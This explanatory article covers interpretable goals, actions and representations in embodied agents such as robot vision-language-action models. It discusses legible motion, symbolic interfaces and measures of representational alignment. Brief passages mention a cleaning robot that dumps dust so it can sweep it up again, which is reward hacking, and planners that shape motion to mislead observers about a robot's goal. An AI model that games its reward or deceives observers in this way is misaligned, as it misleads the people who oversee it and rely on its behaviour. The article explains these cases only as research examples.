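# Interpretable goals and actions in embodied agents, and the case for representations compatible with human knowledge

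## What a learning agent's goals, actions and representations are

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated world, such as a robot, a driving system or a video game character. Engineers once specified by hand what such a system should attend to and what it should achieve. Many agents now learn these things from data, and in doing so form an internal description of their surroundings that nobody wrote and that may not divide the world as people do. Researchers who study interpretable goals and actions ask whether people can find out what such an agent is aiming for and what it is doing at a given moment. They also ask whether its internal description is compatible with human knowledge, meaning that people can easily recover from it the concepts they use for the same task, such as "cup", "upright" or "near the edge".

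*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) counts virtual avatars and smart glasses as embodied agents alongside robots. It excludes machines that a person controls remotely or that follow a fixed program, because they lack an agent's autonomy and adaptability.

One example can illustrate most of the terms in this section. A robot with an arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop, and set it down next to the person who asked for it. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example and lists as important how efficient the movement is, which way the mug points, and how far it stays from the user's possessions.

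### From observation to action

The robot's observation consists of its sensor readings, which include camera images and current joint angles and, on some machines, touch, force or sound. The observation never captures the full situation, which the field calls the state. For example, an ordinary camera image doesn't show how hot the coffee is, and the arm may briefly hide the mug. Bobu and colleagues therefore let the agent use a history of observations in place of the state, which it can't access.

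The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into the next action. It is written π(*a* | *o*), the probability of each possible action *a* given the observation *o*. A 448 by 448 pixel colour picture contains about 600,000 numbers, and sliding the mug a few centimetres changes thousands of them, but the task depends on only a handful of facts about the mug and the laptop. A rule that tied single pixels to motors would therefore work badly. Instead, the policy first computes a representation φ(*o*), an internal description of what the sensors deliver, and then chooses the action from it, which is written π(*a* | φ(*o*)). Bobu and colleagues, drawing on cognitive psychology, use the same notation to describe people. Someone carrying coffee ignores most of what they see and keeps a small summary that serves the task.

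A neural network has no clear boundary between φ and the choice of action. It is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Activations in the first layers follow the picture closely, and those in the last layers are nearly motor commands. The representation is the information that the activations in between carry. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every new picture, so finding out what the network is computing about the laptop at a given moment requires looking at the activations.

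### Learning from demonstrations and from reward

The most direct way to get a policy is imitation learning, which trains the policy on recordings of people. A person steers the arm through the errand many times, and the recordings pair each observation with the action the person took. Training then adjusts the weights to give the recorded actions a high probability, by maximising the average of log π(*a* | *o*) over the recordings. Bobu and colleagues point out that this method needs no model of the person, but it copies the person's clumsiness along with the skill and handles situations unlike the recorded ones badly. The recordings also include the detour around the laptop but not the reason for it.

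In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation, higher for better. The agent tries out actions, and training shifts its policy towards those that bring a larger total reward. Suppose the designer awards 10 points for a mug standing at the far side of the desk and takes off 1 point per second. The straight path, over a laptop's keyboard, takes 6 seconds and earns 4 points. The detour around the laptop takes 8 seconds and earns 2. Training that works correctly will favour the straight path, because the reward has no term for the laptop. If the designer also takes off 5 points whenever the mug passes above the laptop, the straight path earns −1 and training will favour the detour.

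Writing such terms by hand is laborious, so some researchers have the robot infer the reward from what people do, such as their demonstrations, corrections, or choices between two movements. Bobu and colleagues expect this "reward learning" to carry over better to new situations, because it is meant to capture why a movement is good. It requires a lot of data and an assumption about how people's behaviour reveals their preferences.

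In practice, developers combine reinforcement learning with imitation. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described how it used reinforcement learning to raise the success rate and throughput of π\*0.6. π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. According to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), its successor learned partly by imitating episodes that π\*0.6 produced during reinforcement learning, which were included in the training data along with good and bad human demonstrations. A preference that one policy learned from a reward can therefore pass to another through imitation.

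### What "goal" can mean

People use "goal" for at least three things in the coffee errand. The first is the instruction, "bring me the coffee". The second is the reward, a points scheme that favors speed, which the instruction doesn't mention, and may not account for laptops. The third is whatever in the trained network steers the arm. This might be an encoding of the mug in its final place, or only a learned path through the air that happened to score well. A bystander who watches the arm and concludes "it's bringing her the coffee" attributes a goal to the robot, and that goal may match the instruction better than it matches what is in the network.

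This distinction matters in practice. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, on groups of simulated tasks, and in some runs replaced the instruction with an empty line. In one group, success fell from 90% to 6%, so the robot relied almost entirely on the instruction to select the task. In another, it fell only from 88% to 62%. These figures are rough, with 50 episodes per group, but in most of the second group's episodes without an instruction, the robot still completed the task, presumably because the scene alone was enough to trigger the trained behaviour.

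Ai and colleagues explain that if the robot always does the same thing in a given scene in the training data, a model will often ignore the instruction there. They tested π0.7 by asking it to do the opposite of what its data showed, putting the rubbish in the bin for dishes and the dishes in the rubbish. It did markedly better than its predecessors, which suggests that the gap between instructing a robot and steering it can shrink, at least when the instruction conflicts with the training data in this way.

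A policy that has learned a single task has the goal built into its weights. A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as an input, π(*a* | *o*, *g*), so the same weights work for coffee, washing up and fetching a pen. The goal *g* can be a sentence, a set of coordinates or a picture of the desired result. People can read *g* because they supplied it, but the activations that steer the arm may not follow it, as the runs with the empty instruction show.

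Autotelic agents supply *g* themselves. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) defines autotelicity as the ability to set one's own goals and learn to achieve them from one's own learning signals. The idea is inspired by children at play, who discover an effect by chance, try to reproduce it, and move on when it becomes too easy. An autotelic robot alone with the mug might set itself the goal of standing it upside down and practise until it succeeded. An onlooker would have no instruction from which to learn this goal. Sigaud and colleagues concede that an agent that chose goals with no regard for people would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose teaching the agent, which could influence either how it represents goals or which ones it pursues.

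### Motor commands, skills and described acts

"Action" has an equally wide range of meanings. The lowest-level actions are motor commands, which set a target angle for every joint, or a target position for the hand, many times a second. Skills such as grasping or pouring are a level higher, and each takes hundreds of commands. The highest-level actions are acts as people describe them, such as "clear the table" or "bring me the coffee". These combine several skills and are complete only when the world has changed as intended.

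π0.7 has a place for each. Its prompt can contain a task ("clean the kitchen") and a subtask ("open the fridge door"), while its output consists of commands for the joints or the hand. On most of the company's robots these arrive 50 times a second, and a simple feedback controller pushes each joint towards its target. The levels do not determine one another. As Ai and colleagues note, "open the fridge door" leaves open how the hand should take the handle. In the other direction, the same finger movement is a grasp when the mug is there and a snap at empty air when it is not, and the same grasp may belong to clearing the table or to serving coffee.

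Words and motor commands also group movements differently. Putting a mug *on* a closed laptop and putting it *next to* the laptop may differ by only a few centimetres at the end of a long trajectory. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) argues that existing VLAs are trained with little regard for this, because their training measures error as distance in the space of physical movements and implicitly assumes that a small error there also preserves the distinctions that language makes. By that measure, the two placements are nearly the same, although the difference matters to the laptop's owner.

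### How a VLA gets from picture and instruction to movement

The term "vision-language-action model" dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large model trained on text and images and then trained further to output robot actions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* recounts the best-known demonstration. Told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot moved it towards her photograph, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. RT-2 produced movements much as a language model produces words. Engineers divided the range of each motor value into intervals and gave each interval a token, the unit in which language models read and write. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this method leaves the language model's output stage unchanged, but it is slow and works poorly for fast, dexterous movement.

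Many newer models therefore have two parts, a vision-language backbone and a smaller "action expert". π0.7, which Ai and colleagues describe, has about five billion parameters (adjustable weights), with roughly four billion in the backbone and 860 million in the expert. For the coffee errand, it would work as follows.

The input includes the current picture from each of up to four cameras and up to about five earlier ones from each, taken a second apart. A vision encoder turns the pictures into a fixed number of vectors. The joint angles and the text of the prompt are also converted to vectors. The prompt might include the task, a subtask such as "pick up the mug", and a few labels describing how to do it. One of these labels, a quality score from 1 to 5, is very like a reward but is given as part of the instruction. Human annotators graded the training episodes on this scale, and at run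 time the operators always request a 5.

The backbone processes these vectors layer by layer. Information passes from the pictures to the words but not back, so the activations for the word "mug" can depend on what the cameras show. The action expert uses these activations to produce an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future commands that covers one second of movement at 50 commands a second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before it switches to a new chunk based on newer pictures.

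The expert generates the chunk by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plausible movement in small steps. *AdaVLA* (2026) sets out the usual form. Take a recorded chunk *A* and a chunk of pure noise *ε*, and mix them in proportion τ, between 0 and 1:

*A*<sub>τ</sub> = (1 − τ) *ε* + τ *A*

The mixture is noise at τ = 0 and the recorded movement at τ = 1, and the direction from the noise to the movement is *A* − *ε*. During training, the expert receives the mixture, the value of τ and the backbone's activations, and learns to predict that direction by minimizing the squared error. At run time there is no recording, so the expert starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves the chunk part of the way, and repeats. π0.7 does this five times.

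Flow matching starts from noise because people may demonstrate the same task in different ways. Some demonstrators carried the mug round the front of the laptop and others round the back. A network that had to output one best guess would tend towards the average of the two routes, which goes straight across the keyboard. With flow matching, different starting noise produces different movements, each of which can follow one complete route round the laptop.

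Designs vary around this pattern. The models in *VLAFlow* (2026) output 16 steps at a time by default. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, unveiled in November 2026, uses one model to analyse instructions and video and make a plan, and another to generate the movement commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. The related models described in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) predict how the scene will develop and derive the commands from that prediction.

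People can inspect some of what passes between the parts. In π0.7, a separate high-level policy can write subtasks in plain English, such as "pick up the mug", and an image generator can supply pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. But these are inputs to the policy that moves the arm. That policy turns them into joint movements through the activations of the backbone and the expert, which people can't read in the same way. The expert gets information about the scene only from the backbone's activations, so it can't restore anything they leave out about the laptop. For this reason, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) calls the backbone's understanding a direct bottleneck on the quality of the action.

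### From written states to activations

An engineer using older methods would have written out the coffee robot's representation by hand. It might be a list of features, such as the tilt of the mug in degrees and its distance from the laptop in centimetres, or a graph in which "mug" and "desk" are nodes and "on top of" is the link between them. The goal would be written in the same terms. When the arm swerved, the engineer could look up which value had changed. But as Bobu and colleagues stress, nobody can list in advance everything a person may care about. A robot whose list leaves out the laptop will carry coffee over it, even though the engineer can read everything on the list.

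An agent that learns doesn't need the list, so it also lacks the list's labels. π0.7's training includes questions about pictures and object-locating tasks that call for answers in human terms, but it doesn't specify which activations should represent "laptop", or require the action expert to use the same ones when it plans the detour. Grant and colleagues note that in traditional robotics the models of movement and control are inspectable by construction, whereas when a VLA fails, engineers have had no principled way to learn why beyond watching what it does. The network's state as the mug tips towards the keyboard would be a very long series of unlabelled numbers.

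## What it means for an agent to be compatible with human knowledge

An agent can be compatible with human knowledge in its movement, in its interface with people, or in its internal representation. Its movement is compatible if people can read its behaviour, as when a person sees from the way a robot's arm moves which cup it is reaching for. Its interface is compatible if it can explain itself in human terms, for example by telling her in words she knows why it went round the laptop. Neither requires her to be able to read the robot's activations. A compatible representation is a step towards the strongest claim, that the agent uses human categories internally. An agent can have any one of these three kinds of compatibility without the others.

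### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties of a robot's movement, predictability and legibility. Predictable movement matches what an observer expects once she knows the goal. Legible movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early and correctly. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares predictable movement to the usual scrawl people use in a diary, which their friends would expect, and legible movement to the more careful handwriting they use when somebody else has to read it.

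Both properties require a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, an expectation psychologists call the principle of rational action. They model efficiency with a cost function *C*, such as the length of the path. The most predictable path is then the one with the lowest *C*, and a path's predictability score is exp(−*C*).

For legibility, suppose the observer has seen the hand travel from its start *S* to a point *Q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal *G* depends on how likely she thought *G* was beforehand, *P*(*G*), and on how likely this stretch of path would be if *G* were the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that costlier paths are exponentially less likely, and they approximate the sum over all the ways the hand might continue by the cheapest one. This gives

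*P*(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ *P*(*G*) · exp(−*C*(*S*→*Q*) − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*))

where *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*) is the lowest cost of getting from *Q* to *G*. The fraction compares the cost of reaching *G* by way of the path seen so far with the cost of the best path from the start.

For example, suppose an arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that stand 12 cm apart. The hand starts 43 cm back from the cups, on the line midway between them. The cost is the path's length in centimetres, and the observer at first thinks both cups equally likely. If the hand heads straight for its cup, then after 10 cm it is 33.4 cm from the right cup and 33.9 cm from the left. The other terms are the same for both cups and cancel, so the probability of the right cup is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>), or 62%. If the hand swings out to the right first, it can be directly in front of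 its cup after 10 cm, 35 cm from the right cup and 37 cm from the left. The probability is then 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−2</sup>), or 88%. The swing lengthens the whole path from 43.4 to 45 cm, which cuts the predictability score to about a fifth of the straight path's.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ *P*(*G*<sub>true</sub> | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

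Here *f*(*t*) can be the time remaining. Weighting the probabilities after 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm by 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives a rough score of 0.78 for the straight path and 0.93 for the swung one.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether real observers behave this way. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73; random guessing would have scored 2.5. Other participants imagined the path beforehand and rated how well the video matched it, and the predictable paths were rated 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation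 in people's scores.

The result for HERB fits the theory less well, because people found its straight path no more predictable than its bent one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five further people what they expected HERB to do, and each gave a different answer. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, another that it would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would take the bottle from above. A path is therefore legible or predictable only relative to the cost function a particular observer has in mind, which engineers don't know in advance.

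The formula also fails at the extremes. With two cups, an optimiser can keep raising the legibility score by swinging the hand further out, but a person watching would begin to suspect a malfunction. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit on the path's cost function. In the user studies in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), legibility rose significantly as long as the path stayed under such a limit, and beyond it people became less confident that they knew the robot's intent. Exaggeration doesn't help in some scenes, such as when the robot reaches for the middle of three cups in a row, because any swing points towards a neighbouring cup. It can also be risky near an obstacle, because the optimiser may make the goal clearer by pushing the path closer to the obstacle than people expect.

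None of this refers to what goes on inside the robot. The observer's 88% would be the same whether an engineer programmed the swing by hand or trained a network on recordings of it.

### A shared vocabulary at the interface

Movement can show which cup the robot is reaching for, but not whether the robot would still avoid the laptop if the mug had a lid. To find that out, people need to ask it questions. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems should explain themselves and take advice in symbols that people already understand, whatever the systems use to reason internally. A symbol here is a name for an object, a property or a relation, such as "mug", "upright" or "above".

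Kambhampati and colleagues reach this view by considering the alternatives. People could learn the system's own representation, which they consider a poor way to design our future. Or people and machines could exchange raw data, such as video clips, highlighted regions of a picture or recorded movements. They accept that this can work, particularly for skills that are hard to put into words, but think it takes far too much effort once a task has many steps and explicit rules. Telling a robot "never carry liquids over electronics" is quicker than ranking pairs of videos until it learns the rule. They also reject symbols that a system has invented for its own efficiency, because there is little reason to expect those symbols to match ours.

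One of their own projects shows how an interface can explain decisions without changing the opaque component that makes them. The user lists concepts and gives examples of situations where each one does and doesn't hold, and a classifier learns to recognise each concept from the examples. When the user asks why the system chose this plan over the one she expected, the system samples from its opaque model and uses the samples to estimate a small symbolic model in her concepts. This symbolic model describes the conditions that an action requires and the states that carry a penalty. In the coffee errand, she might ask why the arm didn't go straight across the desk, and the answer might be that moving an open mug above a laptop carries a high penalty. If the listed concepts yield no explanation, the system can detect that its vocabulary may be incomplete and that it needs another concept from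 her.

People can also use the same vocabulary to advise the agent. In another of the group's systems, the user marks which objects matter for an action. An object detector turns the marks into regions of the image, while the network that learns to act still works from pixels and builds its own representation. π0.7's plain-English subtasks are also part of the interface.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers will make mistakes and that the initial list of concepts will nearly always be incomplete. The system may apply "upright" to a mug that the user would call tilted, or misinterpret a demonstration using the concepts it has without detecting that it needs a new one. Better classifiers also wouldn't change the fact that the symbolic model is an approximation built alongside the network. A model that contains "laptop" and fits the robot's choices is useful for predicting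 them, but the network itself may be responding to something that merely goes with laptops, such as a lit screen.

### Recovering the human representation from the robot's

To make a claim about the network itself, one has to compare representations. Bobu and colleagues start from four aims. The robot's representation should capture everything that matters to the person for the task, it should leave out what doesn't matter, people should be able to teach it with little time and effort, and it should lend itself to explanation. They combine the first three in one measure and expect the last to follow almost for free, since a robot that can translate its representation into the person's can show her examples labelled with the translation. The measure is

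ψ(φ<sub>R</sub>, φ<sub>H</sub>) = −min<sub>*F*</sub> Σ ‖*F*<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>R</sub>(*o*<sub>R</sub>) − φ<sub>H</sub>(*o*<sub>H</sub>)‖² − λ · dim(φ<sub>R</sub>)

φ<sub>R</sub> and φ<sub>H</sub> are the robot's and the human's representations. Each starts from its own observations, *o*<sub>R</sub> from cameras and *o*<sub>H</sub> from eyes and ears, of the same events. *F* is a matrix that translates the robot's numbers into the human's by multiplying and adding them. The sum runs over every sequence of states that could occur, including those missing from the training data, and the measure uses whichever *F* makes the total squared error smallest. The last term subtracts a penalty λ for each dimension of the robot's representation, that is, for each number in it. The best possible score is close to zero, and worse representations have more negative scores.

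The translation has to be linear because the aim is to save effort. A large enough network could extract the mug's tilt from a camera picture, but somebody would have to label a huge number of pictures to train it. Bobu and colleagues treat a linear map as a stand-in for "easy to learn". A smaller representation also saves effort because the map has fewer entries to fit. A linear map from two robot numbers to two human ones has 4 entries, whereas one from the 600,000 numbers in a picture has 1.2 million.

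Suppose the person carrying coffee attends to how far the mug is tilted and how near it is to the laptop. Take four situations, written as (tilt, nearness): A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1, 1). Let λ = 0.1. Three robots would score as follows.

| What the robot encodes | Squared error | Dimensions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt plus nearness, and tilt minus nearness | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
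| The same two, and whether the desk lamp is on | 0 | 3 | −0.3 |
| Tilt alone | 1.5 | 1 | −1.6 |

The two numbers of the robot in the top row each combine tilt and nearness. Half their sum is the tilt and half their difference is the nearness, so a linear map recovers both exactly, and the robot's only penalty is 0.2 for its two dimensions. The measure does not require a single activation to stand for a single concept. The lamp adds no error but increases the penalty by another 0.1.

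The tilt-only robot computes 0 in A and C and 1 in B and D, so the map recovers tilt perfectly. For nearness, the map can only multiply the tilt by some number *f*, so its estimate is 0 in A and C and *f* in B and D. Whatever *f* is, the estimate is correct in A and off by 1 in C. In B and D, where the true values are 0 and 1, the squared errors add up to *f*² + (*f* − 1)², which has a minimum of 0.5 at *f* = ½. The total squared error is therefore 1.5. If the map could also add a constant, it would estimate ½ everywhere and the total would be 1, but the ranking of the three robots would stay the same.

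The choice of λ can change the ranking. If λ were above 1.5, the tilt-only robot would rank above the robot in the top row, because leaving out the laptop would help its score more than hurt it. Bobu and colleagues leave λ to the designer and set it to 0.0001 when they apply the measure to earlier robot-arm data. In that data, the researchers had specified the "human" representation as one to four features. Features the robot had learned from an expert came closer to this representation than raw observations did, but the advantage shrank when the features were noisy. With real people, φ<sub>H</sub> is unknown, and Bobu and colleagues say they have no practical method for solving the full equation.

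The size penalty also serves its aim only crudely, since it counts dimensions regardless of what they are for. A heat sensor that tells the robot how hot the coffee is would add the same 0.1 penalty as the lamp if the person's representation doesn't include temperature. Bobu and colleagues consider robots that know something useful the person doesn't, and suggest that such a robot could teach her, but the measure doesn't include any benefit from that knowledge.

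### Agreement on triplets

Even a robot from which people can recover every concept may group situations differently from them. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, define alignment through triplets instead, that is, comparisons of three items that ask which of two is more like the third. A representation φ with a distance *d* answers all such questions at once, and its answers form the set

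*S*<sub>φ</sub> = { (*i*, *j*, *k*) : *d*(φ(*i*), φ(*j*)) < *d*(φ(*i*), φ(*k*)) }

which contains every triplet in which *j* is closer to *i* than *k* is. The robot agrees with the person to the extent that their two sets match. Tian and colleagues use videos of the task as items. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the distance between two videos is the least total effort needed to shift one video's lists onto the other's. The full set covers every possible video, so in practice they work with a sample.

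In a further situation E, the mug is badly tilted but far from the laptop, which gives (2, 0). If the robot encodes tilt as it is but multiplies nearness by 10, recovery is still perfect, because the map only has to divide nearness by 10, and the score remains −0.2. But the robot's triplets no longer match the person's. For the person, C is at distance 1 from A and E is at distance 2, so an upright mug near the laptop is more like A than a badly tilted mug far away. In the robot's representation, C is at distance 10 from A and E is still at distance 2, so E is more like A than C is.

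Tian and colleagues allow for some noise in people's answers by taking the probability of choosing *j* over *k* to be *e*<sup>−*d*(*i*,*j*)</sup> / (*e*<sup>−*d*(*i*,*j*)</sup> + *e*<sup>−*d*(*i*,*k*)</sup>). By that formula, the person would pick C about 73% of the time, while someone using the robot's distances would pick it about 0.03% of the time. Across all five situations there are 30 such questions. The person's distances give a definite answer to 23 of them, and the robot's distances give the same answer to 20 of those 23. High average agreement can therefore hide a disagreement about the cases that matter, which here is whether spilling counts for more than getting close to the laptop.

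A robot can also agree with a person on every triplet when no linear map exactly recovers the person's representation from the robot's. Suppose the person distinguishes tilts of 0, 1 and 3, and the robot encodes them as 0, 1 and 10. Every triplet agrees, but the best linear map from the robot's numbers to the person's leaves a squared error of about 0.49.

Real networks show the first kind of gap. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review of work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, describes a study in which most computer vision models agreed poorly with human similarity judgments until the researchers added a learned linear map, which narrowed the gap. The models had much of the information but weighted it differently from people. Whether that matters depends on how the representation is used. An engineer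 who wants a warning light for "near the laptop" only needs to be able to recover that fact from the representation. But if the robot handles a new situation by doing what worked in the most similar old one, its actions depend on the distances in its representation, and the robot in the example would treat a spilling mug much like a safe one.

Both definitions refer to "the human" representation as if there were only one. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that individuals differ even in how they represent animals. They also describe a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in which number and kinship words aligned best and common actions aligned much less well. This suggests that a universal vocabulary of actions for robots would be hard to build. Bobu and colleagues suggest pooling everyone's features into one representation, aligning the robot to each person separately,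 or starting with the pooled representation and then specialising it. Pooling makes the representation larger and can't resolve disagreements about which differences matter most.

### Task success, values and brains

A robot can succeed at its task without representations compatible with human knowledge. The tilt-only robot delivers coffee well as long as nobody leaves a laptop in its way. Better performance also doesn't reliably bring representations closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which better object recognition models often matched human judgments worse. In another study they cite, models with very high or very low alignment with people needed less data to generalise than models with middling alignment. Compatibility doesn't guarantee success either, since a robot with an ideal representation may still have a weak grip.

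Sharing people's concepts is also different from sharing their values. If the robot in the top row of the table gained 5 points for holding the mug above the laptop instead of losing 5, its representation and its score of −0.2 could stay the same, because the measure depends only on φ<sub>R</sub> and not on how the robot uses it. Bobu and colleagues still present value alignment as one reason to align representations. Their example is a robot that is rewarded for collecting dust, so it dumps dust on the floor to sweep it up again. They trace this to a representation that includes the amount of dust collected but not the dust the robot puts down. Adding the missing feature would make it possible to state the right goal, but someone would still have to state it.

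A robot's movements need to be interpreted with the same caution, because a planner that can choose a path to reveal the robot's goal can also choose one to mislead an observer about it. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the legibility formalism to this kind of deception.

Tian and colleagues deliberately include values in their definition of similarity because they want a representation suited to a person's preferences. In their experiments, a simulated person ranks the videos by reward. In one task, the robot has to push an object to a goal region without entering a forbidden zone. It could earn the same reward in a video where it cuts through the zone as in one where it avoids the zone but stops short of the goal. The two videos would then count as similar, although a real person would describe them very differently. Matching a person's judgments on such triplets is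 therefore closer to agreeing on how good each video is than on what happened in it.

Compatibility with human knowledge is also different from resemblance to a brain. Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain by showing both the same pictures, tabulating how much each one's responses differ between every pair of pictures, and correlating the two tables. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe high correlations for recent vision and language models, and a continuing dispute about what causes them. The φ<sub>H</sub> in the robot measure instead models what a person attends to in a task, which cognitive scientists usually infer from behaviour. A handwritten list containing just tilt and nearness would score −0.2 on this measure without resembling a brain. A network could also correlate well with recordings from the visual cortex even if nobody could recover "near the laptop" from it.

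### The soup can and the spot where it stands

Suppose the robot always finds the soup can at the same spot on the counter during training. It could learn the category "the soup can" or "whatever is at this spot", and both refer to the same object in every training kitchen. Later, somebody moves the can and puts a box of cereal in its place.

Legibility can't distinguish the two categories during training. The formula treats a goal as a place for the hand to reach, and both goals are at the same place, so *V*<sub>G</sub> is equal for both along any path. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely will still think so when the hand arrives, however much the hand exaggerates its movement. Once the can has moved, the hand's movement becomes informative, and a person who asked for soup can see at once that something is wrong if the hand sets off clearly towards the cereal.

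The interface has the same weakness. If the classifier for "soup can" was trained only on the training kitchens, it may have learned to detect any object at the spot. A report that the robot is fetching the soup can would then be true in all of those kitchens but false in the new one. Kambhampati and colleagues' method of collecting positive and negative examples helps only if the examples include a soup can somewhere else and a different object at the spot.

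For the internals, suppose the person's representation is a single number that is 1 for the can and 0 for anything else, and the robot's is 1 for an object at the spot and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that training contains only two situations, the can at the spot and another object somewhere else. The person's number can then be recovered perfectly from the robot's, and with λ at 0.1 the robot scores −0.1. A robot that encoded both what the object is and where it stands would score −0.2, so the robot with the wrong category scores higher on the training situations alone. If we add the can elsewhere and the cereal at the spot, the arithmetic is the same as for the tilt-only robot. The first robot's error rises to 1.5 and its score falls to −1.6, while the robot that encodes both facts stays at −0.2.

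The same is true of triplets. Once the new situations are included, a triplet can test whether the can at its usual spot is more similar to the can elsewhere or to the cereal at that spot. A person thinking about dinner picks the can elsewhere, while the robot's representation puts the cereal closer. Both definitions of internal compatibility therefore distinguish the categories in principle, because they cover all possible situations. Any actual measurement covers only a sample, so it can distinguish them only if someone has thought to include cases where they differ.

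The robot that encodes both facts is harder to judge. People can recover "soup can" and "at this spot" equally easily from its activations, and the score of −0.2 doesn't depend on which one its policy uses to steer the arm. Finding out which one it uses takes an experiment that separates the object from its location and checks which the arm follows.

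## Why agents that work alongside people need interpretable goals and actions

Researchers give four main reasons why an agent that works alongside people needs goals and actions that those people can interpret. People have to teach the agent, exchange knowledge with it, judge its work, and coordinate their actions with it. Readable behaviour or an interface in human terms is enough for teaching, communication and coordination, but the need to judge the agent's work is also a reason to make its internal representation interpretable.

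### Teaching an agent that sets its own goals

The argument from teaching concerns autotelic agents, which set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. Sigaud and colleagues begin with a conflict between autonomy and usefulness. If an agent decides what to do entirely by itself, people have no way to get it to do what they need. In outline, the argument is:

1. An agent that sets its own goals is useful to people only if they can influence those goals.
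2. People can influence the goals only if they and the agent can both represent them.
3. Therefore, a useful agent of this kind needs goals that people can represent too.

Such an agent may still benefit from a period without any human influence. Sigaud and colleagues describe experiments with children that start with free play, because the children have to get to know the material before a tutor's signals can guide them. Similarly, a robot that spent the night stacking mugs, a goal it set itself, might carry coffee better in the morning. But the robot is useful only if someone can direct it to use that skill to bring them coffee.

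It is less clear that both sides must represent the goal. People could influence either how the agent represents goals or how it chooses among them, and influencing its choice doesn't require a shared representation. Suppose the robot sets a mug upright beside the laptop and the robot's owner says "good". The praise makes the robot more likely to choose whatever goal it was pursuing, even if she doesn't know which one that was. She will be happy with the result tomorrow if the goal was "mug upright", but if it was "mug near the laptop", she may find the mug lying on its side. People can therefore use praise to influence an agent whose goals they don't know, but they have little control over which goal they reinforce.

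Demonstrations depend more heavily on a common goal. Sigaud and colleagues cite a study of 30 children in which the researchers never saw a child blindly copy the tutor's movements. The children worked out what the tutor was trying to achieve and tried to achieve it themselves. A robot may be unable to copy the movement at all, because its arm doesn't bend like a person's and its cameras view the desk from a different position, but it can still aim for the same result. The tutor has to pick tasks just beyond what the learner can already do, so she needs to see what it is attempting and how far it gets.

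This supports an interface through which people and agents can exchange goals, and behaviour that people can interpret. Sigaud and colleagues hope to go further, with agents that acquire representations compatible with their partners' through social interaction, and they regard the agents IMAGINE and DECSTR as first steps. But to learn the goal "mug upright", an agent only has to distinguish upright mugs from tilted ones in the cases it encounters, and its internal description could do that while having little else in common with the teacher's.

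### Exchanging knowledge in words

Kambhampati and colleagues argue for an interface made of symbols:

1. People need to give an agent knowledge about its task and to get explanations back.
2. Exchanging all of this as raw data, such as pictures and recorded movements, takes more effort than people can tolerate.
3. Symbols save this effort only if people already know what they mean.
4. Therefore, an agent needs an interface in symbols that people already understand.

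Kambhampati and colleagues assert, without measuring it, that the effort is too great, but a rough calculation makes the claim plausible. Suppose the robot knows 50 kinds of object and has to learn one rule of the form "never carry X over Y". There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 such rules. If its owner teaches it by saying which of two videos she prefers, each answer can at best halve the number of remaining rules. Even if she never makes a mistake and the robot always picks the ideal pair, she needs at least 12 comparisons, or 24 videos, to teach a rule such as "never carry coffee over laptops", which she could say in a few seconds.

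Besides saving effort, using her words helps the robot correct her expectations of it. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the model that drives the robot's decisions from the person's model of what the robot will do. She relies on her model when she decides what to tell the robot. If she assumes that every household robot keeps liquids away from electronics, she won't mention the laptop. To correct her, the robot has to change her expectations, which she holds in terms such as "laptop" and "above". She couldn't tell from a video of one successful trip which rule the robot was following.

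Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols to supplement channels such as video, not replace them. They also observe that people invent words even for skills that rely mostly on feel, as basketball players do for their moves.

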